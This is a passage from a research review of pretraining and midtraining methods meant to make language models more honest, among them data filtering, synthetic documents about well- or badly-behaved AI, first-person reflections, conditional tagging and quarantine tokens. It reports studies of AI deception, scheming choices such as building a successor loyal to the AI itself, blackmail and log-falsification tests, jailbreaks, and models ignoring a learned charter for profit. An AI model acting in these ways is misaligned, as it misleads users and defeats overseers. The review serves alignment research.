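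On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Deleting the extra documents hardly lowered the models' general scores. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model. Testing is the greater expense, because every new version of a filter requires training a new model, and the compute contract for the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

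Developers can also filter out parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared deleting whole documents with hiding individual tokens as ways to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, hiding tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for deleting documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. When the labels were poor, the filter still worked with a lower threshold, given enough training.

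One version of Rathi and Radford's method leaves the flagged tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. In principle, this could work for deception: a model could read a murderer's false alibi as part of a story without being trained to write it. But the classifier would have to find the exact words of the lie, whereas Rathi and Radford's only had to find medical language.

### Why removing a disposition is different

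A model cannot easily work out a particular laboratory procedure from other text if it has never read it, but lying requires no such rare information. To lie, a model needs to represent what is true, estimate what the listener will believe, and say something untrue. It can learn the first two from ordinary training text, because they help it predict textbooks, arguments and corrections of common mistakes. The third is easy for any model that can write a false sentence, and stories and jokes contain many examples of false sentences.

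O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which only a small part of the corpus contains, but not for propensities such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. To test this, they compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. With no attack, the filtered model scored 0.00 for complying with harmful requests and the unfiltered one scored 0.16. When the prompt included examples of compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67. After full fine-tuning on harmful answers, they scored 0.56 and 0.55.

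These models are small, and complying with a harmful request is not lying, but the result is still relevant to a reference model. Filtering improved the model's ordinary behaviour, which sets π_ref, the reference model's probabilities, but it did not make the harmful behaviour hard to bring back. Reinforcement learning that rewards persuasive falsehoods would push in the same direction as the fine-tuning attack, and it would start from a model that can still write them.

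The prompt can also supply the information that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but it failed when an attacker also fine-tuned the model. Getting a filtered model to lie would take much less than an abstract. A sentence telling it to assure customers that a product is waterproof might be enough.

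Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering out other text that would be easier to find, such as research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers and documents that encourage it to do so. This filter would select documents by topic, so it would not need to detect whether the writers were sincere. The team did not test whether such filtering makes a model less likely to deceive.

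### Filtering by predicted effect

A developer who wants an honest model cares about what a document will teach the model, which may have little to do with the author's sincerity. A novel full of liars might do no harm, and an advice column by a sincere but overconfident writer might teach a model to hide its uncertainty. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict these effects. Given a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), a forecaster estimates the probability that training on the data will noticeably increase the misbehaviour.

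To build and test the forecaster, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 types of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. One dataset consists of journalism advice in which the assistant claims to have done research it never did. The researchers deliberately kept only examples that an AI safety reviewer would not flag. Screening content alone can miss data like this, as it can miss harmful training on false facts.

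The forecaster combines four numbers, none of which requires a person to label a text as honest. Two are scores drawn from a language model's report on a sample of the dataset. They measure how coherently the data encourages the misbehaviour in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The other two are how often that misbehaviour has increased in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already shows it.

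The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. Given one case that led to more misbehaviour and one that did not, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Chance is 50%, and when the researchers simply asked language models for a forecast, the best one scored 65%. Without the two scores from reading the data, the forecaster fell to 74%.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then gave the forecast and the reasons for it to a classifier, which deleted examples it judged to show the predicted misbehaviour. In a test on a mixed dataset, it caught only 21% of the deliberately poor coding answers, compared with 9% for a classifier with neutral instructions and no forecast.

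They also filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The forecast-based filter deleted 244 of them. As a control, the researchers deleted 244 conversations at random. The table gives the average increase in the probability of choosing a misaligned answer after fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion |
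|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter helped all three models compared with no filtering, but random deletion did better on GPT-4.1, and the researchers cannot explain why. Most of the gains are very small. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, giving the filter more to remove, it cut the increase in misaligned answers by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

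The benefit is less clear in open conversation. An AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and an AI judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on unfiltered data raised the average score by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the forecast-filtered data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the filter showed no benefit.

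All these experiments used fine-tuning sets of about 1,000 examples, whereas the main pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had 410 million documents. The forecaster is also better at judging whole datasets than at picking out the examples responsible. It might therefore be more useful for deciding whether to include a website or type of document than for checking individual documents, but Chen, Lee and colleagues have not yet tested it on pretraining.

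## Does removing bad examples or adding good ones change behaviour?

Removing bad examples and adding good ones can both change which action a model picks in a multiple-choice question, and adding good ones has the larger effect. Post-training shrinks these effects, and small amounts of contrary fine-tuning data can erase them. The one study that looked for deception in realistic conversations found little difference between a model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems and one trained on text about badly behaved ones.

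### Removing and adding text about AI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggested filtering out documents about AI systems that deceive their developers, but did not test it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that a model learns from films, news and safety research how people expect AI systems to behave, and then behaves that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

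The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed documents that discussed AI or described robots and other non-human minds doing harm. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. They set the filter to miss as few of the targeted documents as possible, so it also removed harmless ones. It did not target deceptive text, so a fake product review that never mentioned AI would have stayed in the data.

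Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, lectures, research papers and stories. In each document, an AI system faces a difficult choice. It behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each document explains why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative.

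The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one that would give the AI some advantage. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it appear to follow them while being loyal to the first AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions from texts about AI risk. The synthetic documents were based on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were drawn from a textbook and had no matching documents.

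The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns cover only the article questions, first with no description of the assistant and then with a prompt that describes it as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, no description | After post-training, "honest" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
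| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered plus good examples | 4% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Adding good examples cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering out bad examples alone cut them only to 31%. Doing both cut them to 4%, but the extra benefit of filtering largely disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen no examples of AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas the good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Removing discussion of AI risk may also leave a model less able to understand that risk.

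The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. Part of its score may reflect a poor grasp of the questions rather than an expectation that AI systems misbehave. Bad examples did raise misaligned choices to 74%, well above chance, when the researchers added them only in a final billion tokens of training. Each full training run cost about $35,000 and the researchers ran each condition once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

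The questions cover deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and deliberate underperformance. The rates combine all of these, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from questions about deception.

In a separate comparison, the researchers added public-domain fiction that they had rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents written around the test questions. This may be because most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, or because the other documents resemble the test. Even the textbook questions share an author and a format with the article questions, so they differ only modestly from the training data.

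### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model with good examples stayed ahead, but its lead over the unfiltered model shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. Its own rate of misaligned choices rose slightly, from 9% to 13%. The researchers blame the post-training data, because its safety conversations dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests and hardly touched on deception or power-seeking. Better-targeted post-training might therefore have closed more of the gap.

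The KL formula can be used to estimate how much this would help a reference model. In the base models, adding good examples divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about eight, which would offset about 2.1β of extra reward for that choice. In the post-trained models, with no description of the assistant, it divided the odds by about 3.5, offsetting 1.3β. Filtering alone would offset about 0.6β before post-training and 0.2β after it. For comparison, a reward advantage of about 3β would account for the rise in false product claims that Liang and colleagues saw after RLHF.

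Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with bad examples chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model did, 27% of the time against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. But models given the bad examples only late in training still chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time after post-training.

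The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 1.86 million harmless conversations about coding and multiple-choice questions. The models stayed roughly as misaligned as they had been after post-training. But when the researchers trained four of them on plausible but bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four began to give extreme answers to unrelated questions, and the good examples did not consistently protect them. This is a serious weakness for an honest reference model, because a careless grader might reward answers like subtly false medical advice.

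### Writing reflections into web pages

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI systems from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead added comments in the voice intended for the assistant. A language model read part of a web page and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, based on a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as harm, honesty and the use of power. For a page promoting a miracle cure, for example, the model might write that sick people deserve accurate evidence.

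The researchers inserted the reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, at random points in about 10% of the documents, with a special marker before each one. The model learned to predict both the page and the reflection, but the researchers blocked it from using the reflection to predict the rest of the page. It therefore learned web text as usual, along with a voice that comments on that text. Post-training then used conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice, so that the model would connect the voice with its role as an assistant.

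The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues compared five versions:

- an ordinary model;
- a filtered model, which did not learn to predict documents that a classifier had marked as harmful;
- a model that saw reflections from the start of pretraining;
- a model that saw the same reflections only in midtraining;
- a model that saw them in both stages.

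The filtered model is a poor guide to what filtering out deception would do. The classifier used to filter its training data was designed to detect harmful content, so it could easily rate a politely written lie as safe. It also raised many false alarms, including on spam, chemical safety sheets and computer code. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had placed in its most severe category, it gave only 2.7% the same rating and rated 61% benign.

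One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. Across all the dilemmas, the model that saw reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Minder and colleagues report deception separately, using 586 dilemmas, and it was among the categories that improved most. On corrigibility, which means accepting human correction, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices.

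The researchers also treated each choice as a contest between values and used the results to rank 16 values for each model. The two models that saw reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other three, including the filtered model, ranked learning and creativity highest. The first two also agreed better with the constitution, matching 75% and 65% of the pairs of values that the constitution clearly ranks, against 28% to 32% for the others. With only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The rankings are also relative, so a model can rank truthfulness first and still lie often.

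These gains depended heavily on the post-training data. When Minder and colleagues kept the same user prompts but used the original answers, which were not in the voice of the reflections, most of the advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared. A developer who adds reflections to pretraining and then fine-tunes on ordinary conversations might therefore gain little from them. Some of the effect came from pretraining alone. When the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular principle, the model with early reflections still cited it at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited it.

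Neither this method nor the one in *Alignment Pretraining* needs people to label a model's answers as honest. Their standard of good conduct still comes from material that people chose, either the principles in the constitution or the texts about AI risk, which other language models turned into training documents. Six reviewers also checked 83 reflections to help calibrate an automatic judge. If the model writing the documents misjudges some aspect of honesty, it could repeat the same mistake in millions of them, and pretraining gives little protection against such a consistent error.

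### Early or late?

The two projects got different results from adding material late in training. Tice and colleagues got the largest changes in base models by adding documents near the end. A final billion tokens, half of them synthetic, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 1%. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections hardly changed a model's values or its choices in the moral dilemmas. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

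The tests may explain the difference. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe situations very like its test questions, so adding them late in training could be enough to teach the expected answers. The dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are less similar to its reflections. On those dilemmas, the advantage of adding reflections early instead of late also grew with scale, from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the larger model. This suggests that early training could matter more at larger scales, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

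Wording may matter too. On a test of the constitution's principles, the smaller models trained on third-person reflections did little better than those trained on none. A model may not learn the same things from descriptions of good conduct as from first-person accounts by someone who practises it.

The effect of the early reflections was fairly durable. Minder and colleagues removed the internal feature that leads a model to refuse requests, and separately replaced the chat format it had learned. Each change removed most of the models' resistance to jailbreaks, but the models with early reflections still did better on the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of every model. Mixing in earlier safety conversations, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, restored most of what they had lost.

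### How little it takes to undo

Late additions take less compute, because a developer can apply them to an existing base model. Some results are encouraging. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of their intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

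In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions where this effect fails. Their models choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the two lead to different choices.

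After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the midtraining documents largely determined which motive GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. This reduced the rates to 13% for the charter model and 46% for the profit model. In two smaller models, changing the fine-tuning examples also had a greater effect than changing the amount of midtraining.

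The shipping examples did not involve honesty, but the same thing could happen to a reference model that has learned to value the truth. More than 2% of human feedback could easily favour a persuasive falsehood, since hurried evaluators in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues accepted so many wrong answers. However, the remaining 98% of the shipping examples favoured neither motive, while a real post-training set would contain many examples that clearly favour the honest answer, and these might keep the model truthful. A mixture with 10% of examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit weakened both motives.

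When trained with the 2% of contrary examples, the charter model was less likely to follow the rules when they required a more expensive ship. Without those examples, its choices hardly depended on the price. A model meant to be honest might likewise lie only when it would gain a lot, so a low-stakes test could miss the problem.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether describing a rule is enough to make a model follow it. The charter has seven rules, and one set of fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of them. Midtraining on the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that demonstrated the two rules with documents that only described them. This is a problem for honesty because the lies that matter most may arise in situations no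 developer thought to demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, charter documents increased rule-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned through rewards without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the more profitable ship anyway.

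### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

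On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained with good examples did best and the one trained with bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, and all three models did much better overall.

The order did not hold in the chat tests. One of the seven directly tests honesty. It uses real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tend to draw deceptive replies, and a second model checks the tested model's reasoning for deception. On this test, the models with good examples scored about the same as those with bad examples. The two groups differed clearly on only two of the seven tests. The models with good examples did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while those with bad examples did better on a set of questions about human well-being.

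On every chat test, the model trained on either set of documents was at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the documents behaved. If so, the documents were not teaching the model to imitate good characters. They might also have made the model better at recognising tests, but the experiment did not check this.

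In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions had similar average scores. The version with good examples did best on a test of falsifying logs and worst on one that involves verifying long documents. These results cover one kind of document, with about 340 million tokens added late in training. Adding reflections early might still help, but nobody has yet tested that in a model of this kind.

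### What a multiple-choice answer shows about honesty

A base model's probability for each answer letter directly measures π_ref for that prompt. These probabilities show that training has changed what the model predicts an AI will do. But they cover only a single letter, after a question that spells out the honest and dishonest options. A customer who asks whether a jacket is waterproof doesn't list those options, and whether the reply contains a lie may depend on many small word choices.

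The measurements can also differ from what a model would write. When Minder and colleagues asked their post-trained models to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it contained. The researchers therefore showed each four-option question in four orders and added up the log-probabilities for each option, which cancels the preference for a position. The remaining difference between the options is real, but it may be too small to affect the model's ordinary answers. They also used probabilities for the dilemmas, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

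More fundamentally, the questions don't test honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it. In a dilemma about fabricated drug results, the model is told that the results are fabricated and has to choose what an AI should do, so it never has to report a belief of its own. It could choose "report the fabrication" every time and still tell a user that a useless drug works. The answer key can also be debatable. In one question from *Alignment Pretraining*, a user asks an AI whether hidden instructions are influencing it, and the AI has orders not to reveal them. The preferred answer in the key is to tell the user, but GPT-5.2 chose to keep the instructions secret, and the researchers concede that this is arguably just as good.

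A model's stated values may not match its conduct either. After the 2% of contrary examples, the charter model in the shipping experiment could still recite the charter, and its chat answers favoured following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that did follow the rules. Developers would not have found the problem just by asking about its values.

A better test would first estimate what a model believes and then give it a reason to say something else, as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shop. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run this test without new pretraining. It would show whether a model that picks the honest option 91% of the time also tells the truth to a customer in the simulated shop.

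## What does tagging achieve that filtering does not?

A filter deletes text that a classifier marks as bad, while tagging keeps the text and labels it. If both use the same classifier, they steer a model towards the same text. The tagged model also learns language and facts from the text a filter would have deleted, and learns how bad passages differ from good ones. Experiments have found benefits of this kind for offensive language, personal data and harmful requests. The larger studies did not test whether tagging makes a model more truthful, and the result would depend heavily on who or what decides which text is true.

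### How conditional training works

The usual way to use tags is conditional training, which researchers had already used to control the style and topic of generated text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied it to pretraining with scores for undesirable content. Their version has five steps:

1. Split every document into segments, such as sentences or lines of code.
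2. Score each segment with an automatic scorer.
3. Put a "good" token before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before every other segment.
4. Train the model on all of the text, including the tokens.
5. When using the model, start its output with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

Leaving 1% of sentences without a token slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because ordinary text has no such tokens.

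A tag might help with honesty because an untagged model predicts a weighted average over the sources the context suggests, as in the earlier example of the medical reference work and the seller of herbal cures.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context can push the model into writing like Reddit, so whoever writes the context influences which source the model imitates. If the developer supplies the source as a tag, the model no longer has to guess it, and the context loses that influence.

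Suppose the context suggests an 80% chance that the source is deceptive and a 20% chance that it is honest. The deceptive source tells the truth 20% of the time, and the honest source 95% of the time. Without a tag, the model is truthful 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95% = 35% of the time. With a tag for the honest source, it is truthful 95% of the time. The tag divides the odds of a falsehood by about 35. In a reference model, that would offset about 3.6β of extra reward for lying.

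This assumes that the tag identifies the source perfectly. If a careless tagger puts the honest tag on 95% of honest documents and 10% of deceptive ones, the tag is only evidence about the source, and a misleading context still has some influence. In the same context, the model should still give the deceptive source a probability of 30%, and it would be truthful about 73% of the time.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes the target of conditional training as

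$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{good})\propto P(\text{text})\,P(\text{good}\mid\text{text})$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of P(good | text) as the reward and β equal to 1. Tagging can therefore do during pretraining what a first round of penalised reinforcement learning would do afterwards. Korbak describes the outcome of each training stage as the prior for the next.

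The formula also describes the text that a filter would keep if it applied the same scorer to the same segments. In theory, then, tagging makes a model no more truthful than filtering would. Any advantage must come from what the model learns from the text that a filter would delete. That text contains useful facts and language, especially when the filter removes a whole document because of a few bad sentences. It also contains passages where a good sentence follows a bad one, such as a correction after a false claim. A model trained only on clean text gets little practice at writing good text after bad, and it may add more falsehoods when a user's prompt opens with one.

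To use a tagged model as a reference, a developer would put the good token before each answer when calculating the reference's probabilities. Without the token, the reference would again average over sources, and the KL penalty would keep the model being trained close to that average.

### The first pretraining experiments

Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use the scores: tagging, filtering, unlikelihood training (which trains the model to avoid the words in bad segments), and two methods that give better segments more weight.

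"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares training methods on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. On the first task, the average toxicity score of the models' output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags.

Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat tagging on Python style, but it did more damage to general ability. The researchers estimated the damage by measuring how far each model's predictions were from those of a much more capable model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code. By this measure, filtering did worst of all the methods on personal information and Python. On offensive language, the filtered model was also less accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the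 tagged model was slightly more accurate.

Tagging had a less clear advantage on other tests of ability. After fine-tuning on eight language tasks, the tagged, filtered and ordinary models' average scores were within about one point of each other. When each model had 100 attempts per programming problem, only the filtered model matched the ordinary one.

The comparison also favored tagging because the tags were more precise. They marked single sentences or lines, while the filter deleted whole documents with a low average score and repeated the remaining ones to make up the token count. A filter that works on single tokens, like the one Rathi and Radford used for medical text, might narrow the gap.

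Tags worked better when the model saw them from the start. On personal information, a model with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while the best model that used the training text's scores only in the second half of training reached 0.0018. Both tagging and filtering also made models more resistant to prompts that another AI had written to provoke bad output, but the prompts kept getting more effective over ten rounds.

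None of the three tasks measured truthfulness. The paper's opening lists falsehoods first among the things models pick up from the internet, but its scorers look for insults, personal details and style errors. A program can usually detect these from the text alone, but it can seldom detect falsehoods and lies that way. Korbak lists truthfulness and honesty among the problems his methods leave open, and suggests that progress may require a training objective that rewards a model for tracking its own uncertainty.

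The small size of these models is less of a concern because *Introspective X Training* (2026) has since tried a similar idea at a much larger scale, with models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Instead of a one-word tag, a reward model writes a short critique that goes before the text. This made training up to 2.8 times as compute-efficient, with particular gains in mathematics and code. However, those gains concern quality, and a well-written false article might earn a good critique.

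### Tags as warnings

A tag can also appear inside the text it describes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserted a warning token at random points in harmful passages, so that it made up 5% of each passage, and never used it in safe text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model therefore learned to predict when a warning was likely.

They then used those predictions to guide the model's writing. At each step, the model considers several continuations and estimates how likely the warning token is to follow each one. A search procedure discards the half with the highest estimates and picks the most probable of the rest. In terms of Korbak's formula, the model has itself learned to estimate P(good | text). A model trained with a warning for deceptive text could likewise check its own draft for the signs of deception that the tagger had been able to recognise.

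Maini and colleagues combined the tags with several other changes to the training data. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after post-training and a further round of harmless fine-tuning on mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
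| The above plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The toxicity-filtered model tested in *Deep Ignorance* also did worse than the unfiltered one when its prompt included examples of compliance. Both results fit the idea that a model needs to train on good continuations of bad text.

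The fall from 20.0% to 8.4% best indicates what the tags contributed, although some of it may come from the search procedure. The headline result in *Safety Pretraining*, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, is the combined effect of all the paper's methods.

The researchers also tried adding the tag only during post-training, to a model with ordinary pretraining. That model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning. They conclude that tags need to be present from the beginning, which agrees with the earlier results on personal information. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the model with early tags seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education.

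All of these tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not honesty.

### Confining bad behaviour to a token

The tags discussed so far describe text that the model has yet to learn from. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used a tag to limit the damage from later training. This matters for a reference model because its fine-tuning examples may include persuasive but false answers that people approved. If the model associated those answers with a special context, it might not repeat them elsewhere.

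The researchers added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode for research purposes and behave well everywhere else. A new token has no earlier meaning that could interfere with the one these documents give it, and developers can stop the model from ever producing it.

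The researchers then gave the model ordinary chat training and fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. During fine-tuning, they used a prompt saying that the model was in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the quarantine token, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, it averaged 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. It also kept harmless habits from the same conversations, such as answering in German, so it had not simply ignored the data.

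There are good reasons not to rely on the method yet:

- A simpler technique did as well or better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, then remove the instruction. This led to less harmful advice than the quarantine token and to about the same amount of other misbehaviour.
- The barrier leaked. When a prompt mentioned a "quarantine" mode in ordinary words, without the special token, the rate of harmful advice rose from 21% to 51%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%.
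- The documents' meaning explained only part of the effect. Documents in which quarantine mode has no effect, or makes the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, also helped. On the broader tests, they achieved about two-thirds of the average reduction that came from documents about unsafe behaviour.
- Success depended on the settings. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Using six times as many documents on the 120-billion model made it worse.

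The method did better in simple reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice. The model trained on documents about several kinds of misbehaviour behaved well outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, the model became more likely to misbehave when a prompt contained such instructions, even without the token.

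The developer also has to know which stage of training contains the bad examples, as O'Brien, Young and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy with a dataset of deliberately dangerous advice, but much harder for an honest reference model, where the bad examples are convincing falsehoods that human reviewers missed and are scattered among honest answers. Quarantining the whole dataset might also stop the model from learning honesty from the good examples.

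### Keeping the tag separate from the text

An ordinary tag is a token in the same stream as the user's words, so a long or carefully written prompt may outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this by feeding the control signal into the model separately. One network, the encoder, processes the signal, and a second network generates the text. The second network can use the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output.

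They also replaced the two labels "good" and "bad" with a much larger set. To create it, they ran the training text through an existing model, Gemma 3 4B, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Another AI screened out unclear features, and the researchers grouped the rest into 844 labels. Each segment of training text came with a list of labels that applied and labels that did not. The researchers also spliced documents together, so that the preceding text would be less useful for predicting what came next and the model being trained would have to use the labels.

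In conditional training, a developer who tags a corpus only for toxicity and later wants to control honesty would have to tag it again and repeat the pretraining. With hundreds of labels, the developer may be able to avoid this by finding a suitable combination of them after pretraining. Castillo and colleagues built a tool that turns a one-sentence description into such a combination.

Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model receives its control signal separately from the prompt, and it followed that signal well even when an opponent added text designed to cancel it. An AI judge scored how strongly each answer expressed a chosen concept. In one such test, the model kept 92% of its original score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which received the concept as an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. A fairer comparison is a model of similar size and training, fine-tuned to follow concepts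 in its prompt. It kept 85%, so the separate signal made only a modest difference in that test. The gap was much wider when the opponent could tune the model's input directly. The model with the separate signal kept 81%, while fine-tuned models kept 33% to 42%. A 400-million-parameter version also beat an ordinary model of nearly the same size trained on the same data.

The model scored slightly lower than the comparison model on most general tests, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers attribute this to repeating the same training data almost ten times, which they did because labelling takes a lot of computation. Even with the repetition, labelling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget. They estimate that labelling a corpus used only once in training would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. A small classifier that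 sorts text into good and bad takes far less computation.

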